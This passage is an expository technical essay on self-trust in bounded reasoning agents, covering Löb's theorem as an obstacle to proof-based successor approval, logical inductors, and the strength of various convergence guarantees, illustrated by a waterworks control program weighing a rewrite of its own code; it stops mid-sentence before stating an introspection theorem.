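# Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees of Self-Trust in Bounded Agents

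## Background: agents that must trust what they become

An agent has self-trust when it gives its later beliefs and choices at least as much weight as its current view of them requires. Self-trust matters most for an agent that can rewrite its own program or build another agent, because it must approve or reject a successor whose reasoning it has not yet done. The problem is harder for *bounded* agents, which cannot immediately work out everything that follows from what they know.

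Suppose a program runs the pumps and dosing valves of a waterworks, and its operators care most about keeping chlorine in the outflow under a limit. An engineer offers the program a rewrite of its own code that plans faster and further ahead. The program can install the rewrite, alter it, or keep its current code. The agent that makes this decision is the *predecessor*, and the agent that runs afterwards is the *successor*. These terms follow the research proposal *seeking collaborators*, where the usual case is also a single agent at two times.

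A property *tiles* if an agent that has it does not prefer to create or become an agent that lacks it. The term comes from geometry, since the property should repeat over time as a tiling repeats across a plane. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust through the same kind of preference. A predecessor trusts its successor if it does not prefer to modify it when given the opportunity, and this claim only has meaning relative to a stated set of possible modifications. The waterworks program might trust its successor when it can change only the pump timings, but not when it can also edit the chlorine check. Demski and colleagues also doubt that a desirable property will tile alone. If the program keeps chlorine low by testing each plan against a model of the pipes, the testing and the model's accuracy have to persist too, so tiling theorems usually cover a whole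 agent design.

Much of the formal work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In the abstract printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares consider artificial agents that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. They address one part of keeping that process aligned with human interests, which is how the first agent reasons about its later versions. Demski and colleagues also apply the same definitions to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system and to AI systems that must let people correct them, since both are in the first agent's position.

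### What the predecessor cannot look up

In general, the predecessor cannot use the easiest check on the rewrite, which would be to run the new code on every possible set of sensor readings and compare the valve settings with the limit. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. A parent that could check its successor's behavior in all scenarios would already know every action the successor will take, so the successor would not be smarter than the parent in any way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the *Vingean principle* in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for humans to predict agents smarter than themselves. The predecessor therefore has to reason about the general quality of the successor's choices without knowing each one in advance.

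People already reason this way about systems whose actions they cannot predict. *Vingean reflection*, an online entry on the subject, gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did not know which moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through game trees, and from that they could conclude that it was choosing moves effectively in order to win. In formal models, this principle means that the predecessor may mention the successor's actions only in general statements. It may use the premise "Every valve setting the successor chooses keeps chlorine under the limit", but not "At six on Tuesday the successor will open valve 4 by a third".

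The restriction also rules out some easy results. Demski and colleagues prove in a few lines that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it picks its entire policy in one maximization and its utility depends only on its outward behavior. They call the theorem "not very satisfying". The agent makes all its choices in one computation, so no part of it is trusting any other part.

### Löb's theorem and the copy that fails inspection

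Proof is the natural candidate for a predecessor that needs to establish something about every choice at once. Engineers already use formal logic where they want extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and Soares and Fallenstein thought artificial agents might want similar confidence before a dangerous self-modification. The idea still has defenders, such as Amin, who argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that systems able to modify themselves should attach a proof to each modification.

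Suppose that predecessor and successor both reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and that both act only on what they have proved safe. The predecessor would like to argue that the successor acts only on proofs, that whatever PA proves is true, and that the successor's actions are therefore safe. It cannot get the middle premise. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "PA proves $\varphi$". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

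$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } \mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi.$$

PA can prove "if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true" only for sentences $\varphi$ that it proves anyway. The same holds for stronger theories of the ordinary kind.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ equivalent to "if PA proves $L$, then $\varphi$". If PA proves $L$, then PA also proves that it proves $L$, since it can check the proof, and the two together give a proof of $\varphi$. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$. With the assumption $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, this gives $\Box L \to \varphi$, which is equivalent to $L$. So PA proves $L$, hence $\Box L$, hence $\varphi$.

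The post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses a toy case to show the problem. A program X must answer one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can see, as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. X can consult an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given sentence, so computing limits play no part in the problem.

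Give X the obvious rule: say yes to chocolate, and accept Y exactly when PA proves that Y wins. Then offer X a copy of itself. With $W(Y)$ for "Y wins", the argument runs:

1. X accepts the copy only if PA proves $W(X)$.
2. $W(X)$ implies that everything X accepts wins, and X accepts whatever PA proves to win. A proof of $W(X)$ would therefore give, for every program Y, a proof of $\Box W(Y) \to W(Y)$.
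3. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove $W(Y)$ for every Y.
4. One such Y is a program that refuses chocolate. PA proves that it loses, so PA would contradict itself.

So if PA is consistent, X turns down an exact copy of itself, even though X does win. Anyone who trusts PA can see from outside that X accepts only winners. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. A consistent theory of ordinary strength cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, so a proof-based agent cannot rely on that claim to approve a successor that uses the same theory.

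An agent can trust its successors for a while if it starts with a stronger theory than theirs. For example, an agent that uses Peano arithmetic (PA) plus an axiom scheme stating that PA's theorems are true can trust a successor that uses PA alone. Ten such layers allow ten handovers, each to an agent that can prove less than the one before. An infinite stack of layers does not help much, because the first handover goes to an agent with finitely many layers, which allow only finitely many more handovers.

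Another way out is to change the ground for approval. Let X accept Y when PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and that X would accept everything Y accepts. A copy of X passes immediately, since X certainly accepts whatever X accepts. Judged from outside, by someone who trusts PA, X still wins. But PA cannot prove that it does. A proof that X wins would include a proof that X rejects the chocolate-refuser, hence that there is something PA does not prove, hence that PA is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. So the agent accepts its copy without being able to prove that its own rule is safe. (Limits on the length of proofs change the picture again, because Löb's theorem then takes a bounded form.)

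Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but they note that he drew no positive tiling result from this. The absence of an obstacle does not give the predecessor a reason to approve anything. For that, it needs an account of how its present probabilities should relate to its later ones, and classical probability theory has a simple one.

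### The exact identity of the classical reasoner

Suppose the waterworks program gives probability 0.70 to the claim H, that the rewrite would keep chlorine under the limit through next spring's floods. Tomorrow the engineer will run a trial on a spare tank. The program's probabilities today are:

| | Trial passes | Trial fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| H false | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
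| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

After a pass, the program's probability for H will be 0.54/0.60 = 0.90. After a failure it will be 0.16/0.40 = 0.40. The average of tomorrow's probabilities, weighted by today's chances of each, is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70, exactly the figure it started from. With $P_0$ for today's probabilities, $P_1$ for tomorrow's and $E_0$ for today's expectation,

$$P_0(H) = E_0[P_1(H)].$$

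This is an instance of the law of total expectation. It has no error term and holds between any two dates.

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger condition, which he called *reflection*, as a principle of rational belief: $P_0(H \mid P_1(H) = r) = r$. For example, today's probability for H, conditional on tomorrow's probability being 0.90, is 0.90. Averaging over the possible values of $r$ gives back the identity above. A reasoner that violated the identity and traded at its own probabilities could expect to lose money. If it sold a one-dollar bet on H for 70 cents today while expecting to buy such bets for 75 cents tomorrow, it would expect to lose 5 cents on each.

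The same table shows why the predecessor should prefer tomorrow's opinion to today's. A reasoner that assigns probability $p$ expects a squared error of $p(1-p)$. Today that is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Tomorrow it will be 0.09 after a pass or 0.24 after a failure, for a weighted average of 0.15. The predecessor expects the successor's opinion to be more accurate than its own without knowing what that opinion will be, which is the kind of trust the Vingean principle requires.

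This identity depends on two conditions. First, the predecessor must expect to revise its beliefs by conditioning on what it learns, without forgetting or tampering. Someone who expects to be drunk tonight has no reason to adopt now the confidence about driving they expect to have then, and the identity could fail in the same way if a rewrite changes how the program updates. Second, the predecessor must know all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which no real program does.

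### Uncertainty about what follows

The 0.70 in the example reflects uncertainty about next spring's weather as well as about the code. If the rewrite is instead run in simulation on last spring's fixed sensor record, arithmetic alone determines whether chlorine stays under the limit. The predecessor may have read every line of the code and still not know the answer, because the simulation takes a month to run. *Logical uncertainty* is this uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a Rube Goldberg machine in a box: a reasoner can know exactly which machine the box contains and still not know which chute the ball will come out of.

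Classical probability does not allow uncertainty about mathematical claims. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same reasoning, if the claim is false, the Bayesian must give it probability zero. I. J. Good recognized this problem as early as 1950.

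The classical identity holds trivially for the simulated flood because the ideal reasoner gives the right answer probability 1 both today and tomorrow. It has exact self-trust about its successor's computations because it has, in effect, already done them, so it is the only reasoner that never faces the Vingean problem.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that letting a bounded reasoner ignore an implication until it has found a proof leaves open the important question of what probability to assign before then. The Dutch book argument, the usual justification for the laws of probability, does not settle this question either. The argument is that a reasoner whose probabilities violate the laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues observe that this tacitly assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the reasoner. If the bookmaker has done a calculation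 that the reasoner has not, the reasoner's losses are not evidence of irrationality.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues still use bets to test a reasoner, but they limit what the bookmaker can do. They treat the reasoner as a market that sets a price each day for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents on day $n$, written $P_n(\varphi) = 0.75$, means that the reasoner gives $\varphi$ a probability of 75%. The market is paired with a slow theorem-prover, called a *deductive process*, which releases a finite list of sentences each day that includes all earlier lists. In their standard example, the list for day $n$ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

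A *trader* is a strategy for placing buy and sell orders based on the day and the history of prices. An efficient trader must produce its orders for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, and those orders must vary continuously with the prices. Continuity lets the market price self-referential sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought this sentence at any price below 50 cents and switched abruptly to selling at 50, there would be no price at which it did nothing. When its orders shift gradually from buying to selling, they must pass through zero at some price, and the market can set the sentence's price there.

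Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the theorem-prover releases that sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 it has spent 4.50 dollars, and the theorems released so far don't rule out that its shares are worthless. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost 5 dollars and are worth 10 dollars, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. It never risked losing more than 4.50 dollars, and its gains grow without limit. A trader *exploits* a market when its net worth is bounded below but not above, across all days and, on each day, every assignment of true and false that respects the logical connectives and the theorems released by then.

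A trader can exploit a market without owning shares of any provable sentence. Suppose PA proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$. Ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost a total of 5 dollars. Once the theorem-prover outputs the disjunction, the bundle is worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining truth assignment. The trader can repeat the purchase for as long as the market offers those prices.

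A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it, and such a market is called a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their proof uses an algorithm, LIA, that sets prices against a growing pool of traders. They also derive many good epistemic properties from the criterion alone.

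One of those properties applies directly to the waterworks. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "on simulated flood number $n$, the rewrite keeps chlorine under the limit". Suppose that every $\varphi_n$ is true, that a computer can write down the $n$th sentence in time polynomial in $n$, and that the only way to prove each one is to run the simulation, which takes longer as $n$ grows. Then $P_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 1, even if the proof of $\varphi_n$ will not arrive until a thousand years after day $n$. Otherwise a trader could buy $\varphi_n$ whenever its price fell below, say, 95 cents, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents and start again. If the price dipped that low infinitely often, the trader would make unlimited money while risking at most a dollar at a time, so the dips must stop. This comes very close to what the Vingean principle requires, since the predecessor gains confidence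 in the successor's behavior on a case well before it could compute that behavior.

The criterion sets no deadline for the dips to stop. It forbids only unlimited winnings, so it permits a thousand dips, which would earn this trader at least 50 dollars, or a million, which would earn at least 50,000. Garrabrant and colleagues show that replacing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days still leaves a logical inductor. Demski and colleagues remark that its early beliefs "can be almost anything". Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems about self-trust are also asymptotic, recovering versions of the classical identity with convergence in place of equality. But the waterworks program must install or refuse the rewrite on a particular day, perhaps day 400, so the question is what a predecessor can conclude on the day it must decide.

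## Five kinds of guarantee and what each permits

Let $e_n$ be the waterworks program's error on day $n$, a number between 0 and 1. It might be the gap between the price $P_n(\varphi_n)$ and the truth about simulated flood $n$, or the gap between the two sides of the classical identity. Theorems about bounded reasoners give five kinds of guarantee about such errors, which differ in how large an error they allow on day 400.

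### Averages and limits

An *average guarantee* states that the mean error tends to zero:

$$\forall \varepsilon>0\ \ \exists T_0\ \ \forall T\ge T_0:\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T} e_n<\varepsilon.$$

In words, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a day $T_0$ from which the mean error to date stays below $\varepsilon$. Suppose the error is 1 on square-numbered days (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 0 on all others. The first million days include 1,000 bad ones, so the mean is 0.001. In general, the mean over the first $T$ days is at most $1/\sqrt{T}$, so it tends to 0. But the error itself does not converge, and it is 1 on day 400, when the program must decide, because 400 is 20 squared.

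Some tiling theorems take this form. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a weaker version for sequences of sentences where a fast program can determine whether the earlier sentences are true before the next forecast is due. In this version, the average of price minus truth value tends to zero, so overestimates can cancel underestimates. If half of the sentences are true, with no pattern that an efficient trader can detect, a constant price of 0.50 meets this guarantee even though it is off by 0.50 every day.

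An *asymptotic guarantee* states that the error itself tends to zero:

$$\forall \varepsilon>0\ \ \exists N\ \ \forall n\ge N:\quad e_n<\varepsilon.$$

For every tolerance, there is a day after which the error stays below it. This rules out the example with errors on square-numbered days. It also implies the average guarantee, because a finite number of early bad days affects the mean less and less over time. Most theorems about logical inductors have this form, including the one about simulated floods. The guarantee still allows an error of 1 on each of the first million days and 0 afterwards.

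### Counting the bad days

An *exception bound* supplies a number $B(\varepsilon)$ that limits how many days can have an error above $\varepsilon$:

$$\bigl|\{\,n : e_n>\varepsilon\,\}\bigr|\ \le\ B(\varepsilon).$$

Any sequence that tends to zero has finitely many such days, but the asymptotic guarantee gives no single bound that holds for every sequence it permits. For any proposed bound $B$, a sequence with an error of 1 on the first $B+1$ days and 0 afterwards still tends to zero, yet it has more than $B$ such days.

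The difference matters in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error over many episodes. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) compares two measures of such an agent's performance: its *regret*, which is its total shortfall from the best policy, and the number of episodes in which it fell short by more than $\varepsilon$. A bound showing that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes is an average guarantee. The paper points out that a system for choosing drug treatments could have an optimal regret bound and still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. Standard low-regret algorithms keep making mistakes because their margin of uncertainty about each action widens slowly as episodes pass, so they return to every action infinitely often.

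A count for a single tolerance doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks. An error of 0.04 every day, for example, produces no exceptions at tolerance 0.05. According to Dann and colleagues, many algorithms designed to meet such a count behave this way because they stop learning once their policy is good enough. They propose a stricter standard, *Uniform-PAC* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which requires counts that hold for all tolerances at once with high probability. With counts of the size they consider, the error then tends to zero, again with high probability. Their algorithm UBEV meets the standard with a count that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is small.

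Suppose the bound on the waterworks program's number of bad days were exactly $1/\varepsilon^2$. At tolerance 0.05, it would have at most 400 bad days. Over the first 10,000 days, its mean error would be at most 400/10,000 + 0.05 = 0.09. But the 400 bad days could come at any time, whether on days 1 to 400 or all in the next century.

Dann and colleagues also prove that when outcomes are noisy, no algorithm can have both a finite exception count at small tolerances and an average guarantee on its *expected* regret in every environment. Suppose dosing schedule A works on 60% of days and schedule B on 50%. A program with a finite exception count will, with high probability, try B only a limited number of times and then drop it. If B really worked on 70% of days, the same record could occur by bad luck with some probability, and the program would lose 0.1 per day forever, so its expected losses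 would grow in proportion to time. Uniform-PAC avoids the conflict by allowing the whole guarantee to fail with a small fixed probability. The result concerns learning from chance outcomes, so it does not directly apply to a reasoner whose only uncertainty is logical.

### Attaching a date

A *rate* is a known function $r$ that tends to zero, together with a known day $n_0$, such that

$$\forall n\ge n_0:\quad e_n\le r(n).$$

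A rate $r$ guarantees that, from day $n_0$ onward, the error on day $n$ is at most $r(n)$. It also gives exception bounds, since the error can exceed $\varepsilon$ only before day $n_0$ or before $r$ falls below $\varepsilon$ for good.

An exception bound does not give a rate, even when a computer can calculate every term of the sequence. Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner (2007) note in *Local stability of ergodic averages* that it is fairly easy to construct a computable sequence that tends to zero with no computable bound on how fast. One way is to number all computer programs and run them side by side. Let $e_n = 1/k$, where $k$ is the lowest-numbered program that halts at exactly step $n$, and let $e_n = 0$ if none does. Each program halts at most once, so at most nine days have an error above 0.1. If some method could compute, for every $k$, a date after which the error stays below $1/k$,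 then running program $k$ until that date would settle whether it ever halts. But Alan Turing proved that no method can settle this for all programs.

A *fixed-stage statement*, such as $e_{400}\le 0.05$, has no quantifiers over days. The waterworks program needs a statement of this kind. A rate supplies one for every day from $n_0$, but the bound may be too weak to be useful. For example, the rate $e_n\le 100/\sqrt{n}$ allows an error of 5 on day 400, which is no restriction because the error cannot exceed 1. It permits an error of 1 on every day up to day 10,000 and guarantees an error of at most 0.05 only from day 4,000,000. A fixed-stage statement for day 400 permits any error on day 401, so it implies none of the other four guarantees.

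### One sentence at a time, or many at once

A guarantee can also be weak because it treats each sentence separately. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for each sentence converges to some limit $P_\infty(\varphi)$:

$$\forall \varphi\ \ \forall\varepsilon>0\ \ \exists N\ \ \forall n\ge N:\quad |P_n(\varphi)-P_\infty(\varphi)|<\varepsilon.$$

Here $N$ comes after $\varphi$, so every sentence can have its own date. Convergence that is *uniform* over a set $S$ of sentences needs one date for all of them:

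$$\forall\varepsilon>0\ \ \exists N\ \ \forall \varphi\in S\ \ \forall n\ge N:\quad |P_n(\varphi)-P_\infty(\varphi)|<\varepsilon.$$

If $S$ is finite, the two are equivalent, because the latest of finitely many dates works for every sentence. If $S$ is infinite, each sentence can have its own date without any single date working for all of them. LIA lists only finitely many prices each day and prices every other sentence at 0. So every day it prices infinitely many theorems at 0, even though its price for each of them tends to 1.

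A predecessor usually needs a guarantee in between, because the number of questions it asks about its successor grows with time. Such a guarantee takes finite sets of sentences $S_1\subseteq S_2\subseteq\cdots$ and requires the worst error within $S_n$ on day $n$ to tend to zero. Suppose a reasoner on day $n$ prices the first $\sqrt{n}$ sentences on a list correctly and all the others at 0.50. The price of each sentence converges. If $S_n$ holds the first $\sqrt{n}$ sentences, the worst error is always zero, but if it holds the first $n$, the worst error is 0.50 on every day after the first. When each price converges separately, *some* growing sets work, because one can add the $k$th sentence once the first $k$ prices are all within $1/k$ of their limits and will stay there. The theorem does not specify when that happens, which matters when a predecessor's planning horizon grows.

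For logical inductors, no program can supply the missing dates for all sentences. Suppose a computable function $f(\varphi,\varepsilon)$ gave, for every theorem $\varphi$, a day after which its price stays above $1-\varepsilon$. Garrabrant and colleagues show that anyone could then decide whether a sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other looks for an $\varepsilon$ and a day after $f(\varphi,\varepsilon)$ on which the price is $1-\varepsilon$ or less. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, by another of their theorems, so the second search succeeds. No program can decide provability for a theory strong enough to describe computations, so no such $f$ exists. This proof relies on having sentences of every difficulty, so it does not exclude a computable rate for a restricted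 family such as the simulated floods, where a known amount of computing settles each case.

### Long stable stretches without a rate

A convergence theorem can give some information about dates even without a computable rate. Terence Tao explains how in *Soft analysis, hard analysis, and the finite convergence principle* (2007), using sequences that never decrease and never exceed 1. Suppose the waterworks program keeps a fixed list of 1,000 simulated floods and records the share $x_n$ that it has proved safe by day $n$. The share must converge because it can never fall or exceed 1. But the tolerance alone does not determine a date by which the share must settle, because the share could stay at 0 for arbitrarily long and then jump.

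The time from day 1 to day 301 can be divided into ten stretches of 30 days. If the share rose by more than 0.1 in every stretch, it would rise by more than 1 in total, which is impossible. So the share rises by at most 0.1 in at least one stretch, which begins no later than day 271. The same reasoning applies if the stretches get longer. With checkpoints on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, the share rises by at most 0.1 from some day $n$ to day $2n$, where $n$ is no later than day 512.

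Tao calls this property *metastability*. In general form, for any function $K$ with $K(n)\ge n$ that sets how long the stretch should last,

$$\forall\varepsilon>0\ \ \forall K\ \ \exists n\ \ \forall m\in[n,K(n)]:\quad |x_m-x_n|\le\varepsilon.$$

For any requested length, even one that depends on the starting day, the sequence has a stretch of that length on which it stays within $\varepsilon$ of its value at the start of the stretch. This is equivalent to convergence. If a sequence failed to converge, then for some $\varepsilon$, every day $n$ would be followed by a later day on which the sequence had moved by more than $\varepsilon$. Letting $K(n)$, the end of the stretch starting on day $n$, be that later day would leave no stable stretch. Because the requested length can grow arbitrarily fast with the starting day, the bounds can be enormous. If each stretch must run from $n$ to $2^n$,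 the checkpoints are 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with almost 20,000 digits.

Avigad and colleagues obtain bounds of this kind for John von Neumann's mean ergodic theorem. The theorem states that if a system evolves by a fixed rule and some quantity is measured at each step, the averages of the first $n$ measurements converge as $n$ grows. Avigad and colleagues construct a computable system whose averages have a limit that no program can compute, so no program can compute a rate of convergence for them either. They still bound the start of a stable stretch for every system, using only $K$ and $\rho$, where $\rho$ is the size of the measured quantity divided by $\varepsilon$ and rounded up. If the rule preserves distances and stretches end at a fixed multiple of their starting day, the bound is $2^{O(\rho^2\log\rho)}$. As in Tao's argument, a bounded quantity that can only increase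 limits how many attempts at a stretch can fail. The proof needs at most $2^9\rho^2$ attempts, or 51,200 when $\rho$ is 10.

They also show that to compute a rate of convergence, a program needs only one number beyond the description of the system and the measured quantity, namely the size of the limit.

Exception bounds also guarantee stable stretches. If at most 400 days have an error above 0.05, then at least one of the first 401 separate 30-day stretches has no such day, so a stretch without one must occur by day 12,030. The paper *Fluctuations, effective learnability and metastability in analysis* describes a related procedure that guesses when a sequence has settled and revises its guess at most a known number of times. Having such a procedure is stronger than metastability and weaker than a rate. An exception bound provides one for a fixed tolerance, since the procedure can guess after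 each day with an error above the tolerance that it was the last.

For a computable logical inductor, a program can find a stable stretch in the price of any given sentence by computing the prices and trying $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. The search must end because the price converges. However, a stable price need not be correct. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a claim about a very distant digit of π, whose price may stay at 10% for a long time before moving to 0 or 1. A predecessor also cannot conclude from a stable stretch that the price will remain stable the day after the stretch ends.

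### What a finite number of changes leaves alone

A logical inductor remains one after changes to its prices on finitely many days, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call *closure under finite perturbations*. More exactly, if two markets have computable, rational prices that agree on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, they set every price to 0 on day 23.

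The proof turns a trader that exploits one market into a trader that exploits the other. The new trader copies the old one but, for the altered days, feeds it the prices from the old trader's market, so that it places the same orders from the last altered day onward. The two traders' net worths then differ by at most a fixed amount, so if one is bounded below and unbounded above, the other is too. The substituted prices are stored as a list in the new trader's program. This clearly works when the list is finite, as it is if each altered day has only finitely many nonzero prices. The argument below needs only changes of that sort.

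Suppose someone wants to prove, using only the logical induction criterion, that the price of $\varphi_{400}$, a true sentence about flood 400, is at least 0.95 on day 400.

1. A logical inductor exists. Call it $P$.
2. Let $P'$ have the same prices as $P$ on every day except day 400, and let it price every sentence at 0 on that day.
3. $P'$ differs from $P$ on one day at most, so $P'$ is also a logical inductor.
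4. $P'$ satisfies the criterion, and its price for $\varphi_{400}$ on day 400 is 0.
5. Therefore the criterion does not imply that the price is at least 0.95.

The same argument works for any day and any sentence. It rules out every fixed-stage statement that some possible list of prices would violate, including statements about how the prices on day 400 relate to those on day 500. It also rules out a bound of $B$ on the number of exceptions, because one can ruin $B+1$ days instead of one, and it rules out rates, because one can ruin any day after $n_0$ on which the rate requires an error below 1. Asymptotic guarantees still hold, because ruining finitely many days only postpones $N$. Average guarantees also hold, because ruining $k$ days changes the mean over $T$ days by at most $k/T$.

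The prices that different logical inductors give a single sentence all converge, but they don't share even a bound on when a stable stretch begins. *More or Less Uniform Convergence* (2017) describes results in which, under certain assumptions about a family of sequences, the convergence of every member implies such a bound, a property called uniform metastability. For logical inductors, day 1,000 can't be a shared bound on the start of a stretch from day $n$ to day $2n$ in which the price moves by less than 0.5. If an inductor's prices through day 2,000 are changed to alternate between 0 and 1, it is still a logical inductor, but no such stretch begins by day 1,000.

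The main reply is that a predecessor would run a particular algorithm. Once every detail of LIA is fixed, its price for $\varphi_{400}$ on day 400 is a definite number. Changing that number produces a logical inductor that is no longer LIA, so the argument above does not apply to theorems about LIA itself. LIA has some properties that hold every day. For instance, it sets each day's prices so that its growing pool of traders can gain at most a tiny amount on that day's orders, which gives a starting point for numerical bounds.

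However, a theorem that guarantees an accurate price from LIA on day 400 has to specify both the order in which LIA lists all efficient traders and the order in which it searches through candidate prices. Garrabrant and colleagues leave both open. The $k$th trader on the list places no orders before day $k$, so if the first 400 traders never traded, nothing would push the prices toward the truth through day 400, and the prices would depend only on the search order.

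## What a logical inductor believes about its later beliefs

If the waterworks program is a logical inductor and puts off its decision from day 400 to day 800, its prices will by then reflect 400 more days of theorems and trading. It cannot look up these later prices on day 400, but it can form expectations about them because it has the code that will compute them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove four theorems relating a logical inductor's current prices to its expectations about later ones.

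### Prices for unknown numbers

The theorems use expected values as well as probabilities. A formula is a *logically uncertain variable* if the underlying theory, such as PA, proves that exactly one number satisfies it. One example is $X_n$, the share of hours in simulated flood $n$ during which the rewrite keeps chlorine under the limit. All the variables below lie between 0 and 1.

Since a market prices only sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues build the expected value of $X$ on day $n$ from the prices of $n$ sentences:

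$$E_n(X)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac1n\,P_n(\text{“}X>i/n\text{”}).$$

On day 4, prices of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for "X exceeds 0", "X exceeds 0.25", "X exceeds 0.5" and "X exceeds 0.75" give an expected value of 2.6/4 = 0.65. A more familiar method, which multiplies the price of each interval by the interval's lower end and adds the results, can give an impossible value if the market has not yet learned that X has only one value. If such a market gave a price of 0.9 to both "X is between 0.5 and 0.75" and "X is between 0.75 and 1", the sum would be at least 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.125, but X cannot exceed 1.

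The market's later price is also a logically uncertain variable, since a definite computation produces it. In the formulas below, a quoted expression such as "$P_{800}(\varphi_{400})$" stands for the description of that computation, not its result. The description is short even if the computation would take centuries, so on day 400 the market can price claims about the result.

A *deferral function* $f$ maps each day $n$ to a later day $f(n)$, and some algorithm must compute $f(n)$ in time polynomial in $f(n)$. The functions $n+1$, $2n$ and $2^n$ qualify. A function that chooses between days $n+1$ and $n+2$ according to a digit of π does not qualify if the digit is too distant to compute before that day arrives. The time limit matters because a trader waiting for day $f(n)$ has to recognize it when it comes.

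### Expecting today what one expects to expect

The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *expected future expectations* covers every deferral function $f$ and every efficiently computable sequence of variables $X_n$:

$$E_n(X_n)\approx_n E_n(\text{“}E_{f(n)}(X_n)\text{”}).$$

The symbol $\approx_n$ means that the difference between the two sides tends to zero as $n$ grows. The left side is the market's expectation, on day $n$, of the $n$th variable. On the right, $E_{f(n)}(X_n)$ is its expectation of the same variable on the later day $f(n)$, and the outer $E_n$ is its day-$n$ forecast of that number. With $f(n)=2n$, the case $n=400$ compares the market's expectation about flood 400 on day 400 with its forecast, also made on day 400, of what that expectation will be on day 800.

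A trading argument shows why the two sides must converge. Suppose that on infinitely many days the market values $X_n$ at 60 cents and its own later expectation of $X_n$ at 70 cents. A trader can then do the following:

1. On day $n$, it buys one unit of $X_n$ for 60 cents and sells one unit of the forecast for 70 cents, which leaves it 10 cents in hand. (A unit of $X_n$ is a bundle containing $1/n$ of a share in each of the $n$ sentences that define the expected value.)
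2. On day $f(n)$, it sells the unit of $X_n$ at the market's expectation that day, whatever that is. Call it $v$.
3. It waits until the theorem-prover has verified what the market's expectation was on day $f(n)$. The forecast is now worth exactly $v$, and the trader owes that amount.

The trader keeps the 10 cents because the $v$ it received and the $v$ it owes cancel. Before the forecast settles, the trader can lose at most 90 cents, which happens if $X_n$ turns out to be worth nothing and the forecast a full dollar. By opening one position at a time, it could make unlimited profits at that fixed risk, so such gaps cannot recur forever in a logical inductor's prices. A rigorous version of this argument needs orders that change gradually with prices, and it must account for the market using $f(n)$ sentences instead of $n$ on the later day.

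The trader must be able to sell $X_n$ at the price that settles the forecast, and it can because both prices come from one market. If the successor ran different code, the forecast would settle at the successor's estimate, but the trader could not sell at that estimate. The theorem therefore applies to a program that keeps its code and runs for longer, and it gives no direct reason to trust a rewrite that forms its beliefs in another way. Installing a rewrite is also a choice, and Demski and colleagues study trust in choices for agents that maximize expected utility.

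Garrabrant and colleagues' own proof uses two more general results in place of this trade. Their *introspection theorem* concerns the market's beliefs about its prices on the same day. It takes an efficiently computable sequence of sentences $\varphi_n$, bounds $a_n$ and $b_n$ that may depend on the market's prices, and efficiently computable margins $\delta_n$ that tend to zero. There are then errors $\varepsilon_n$, also tending to zero, such that for every $n$:

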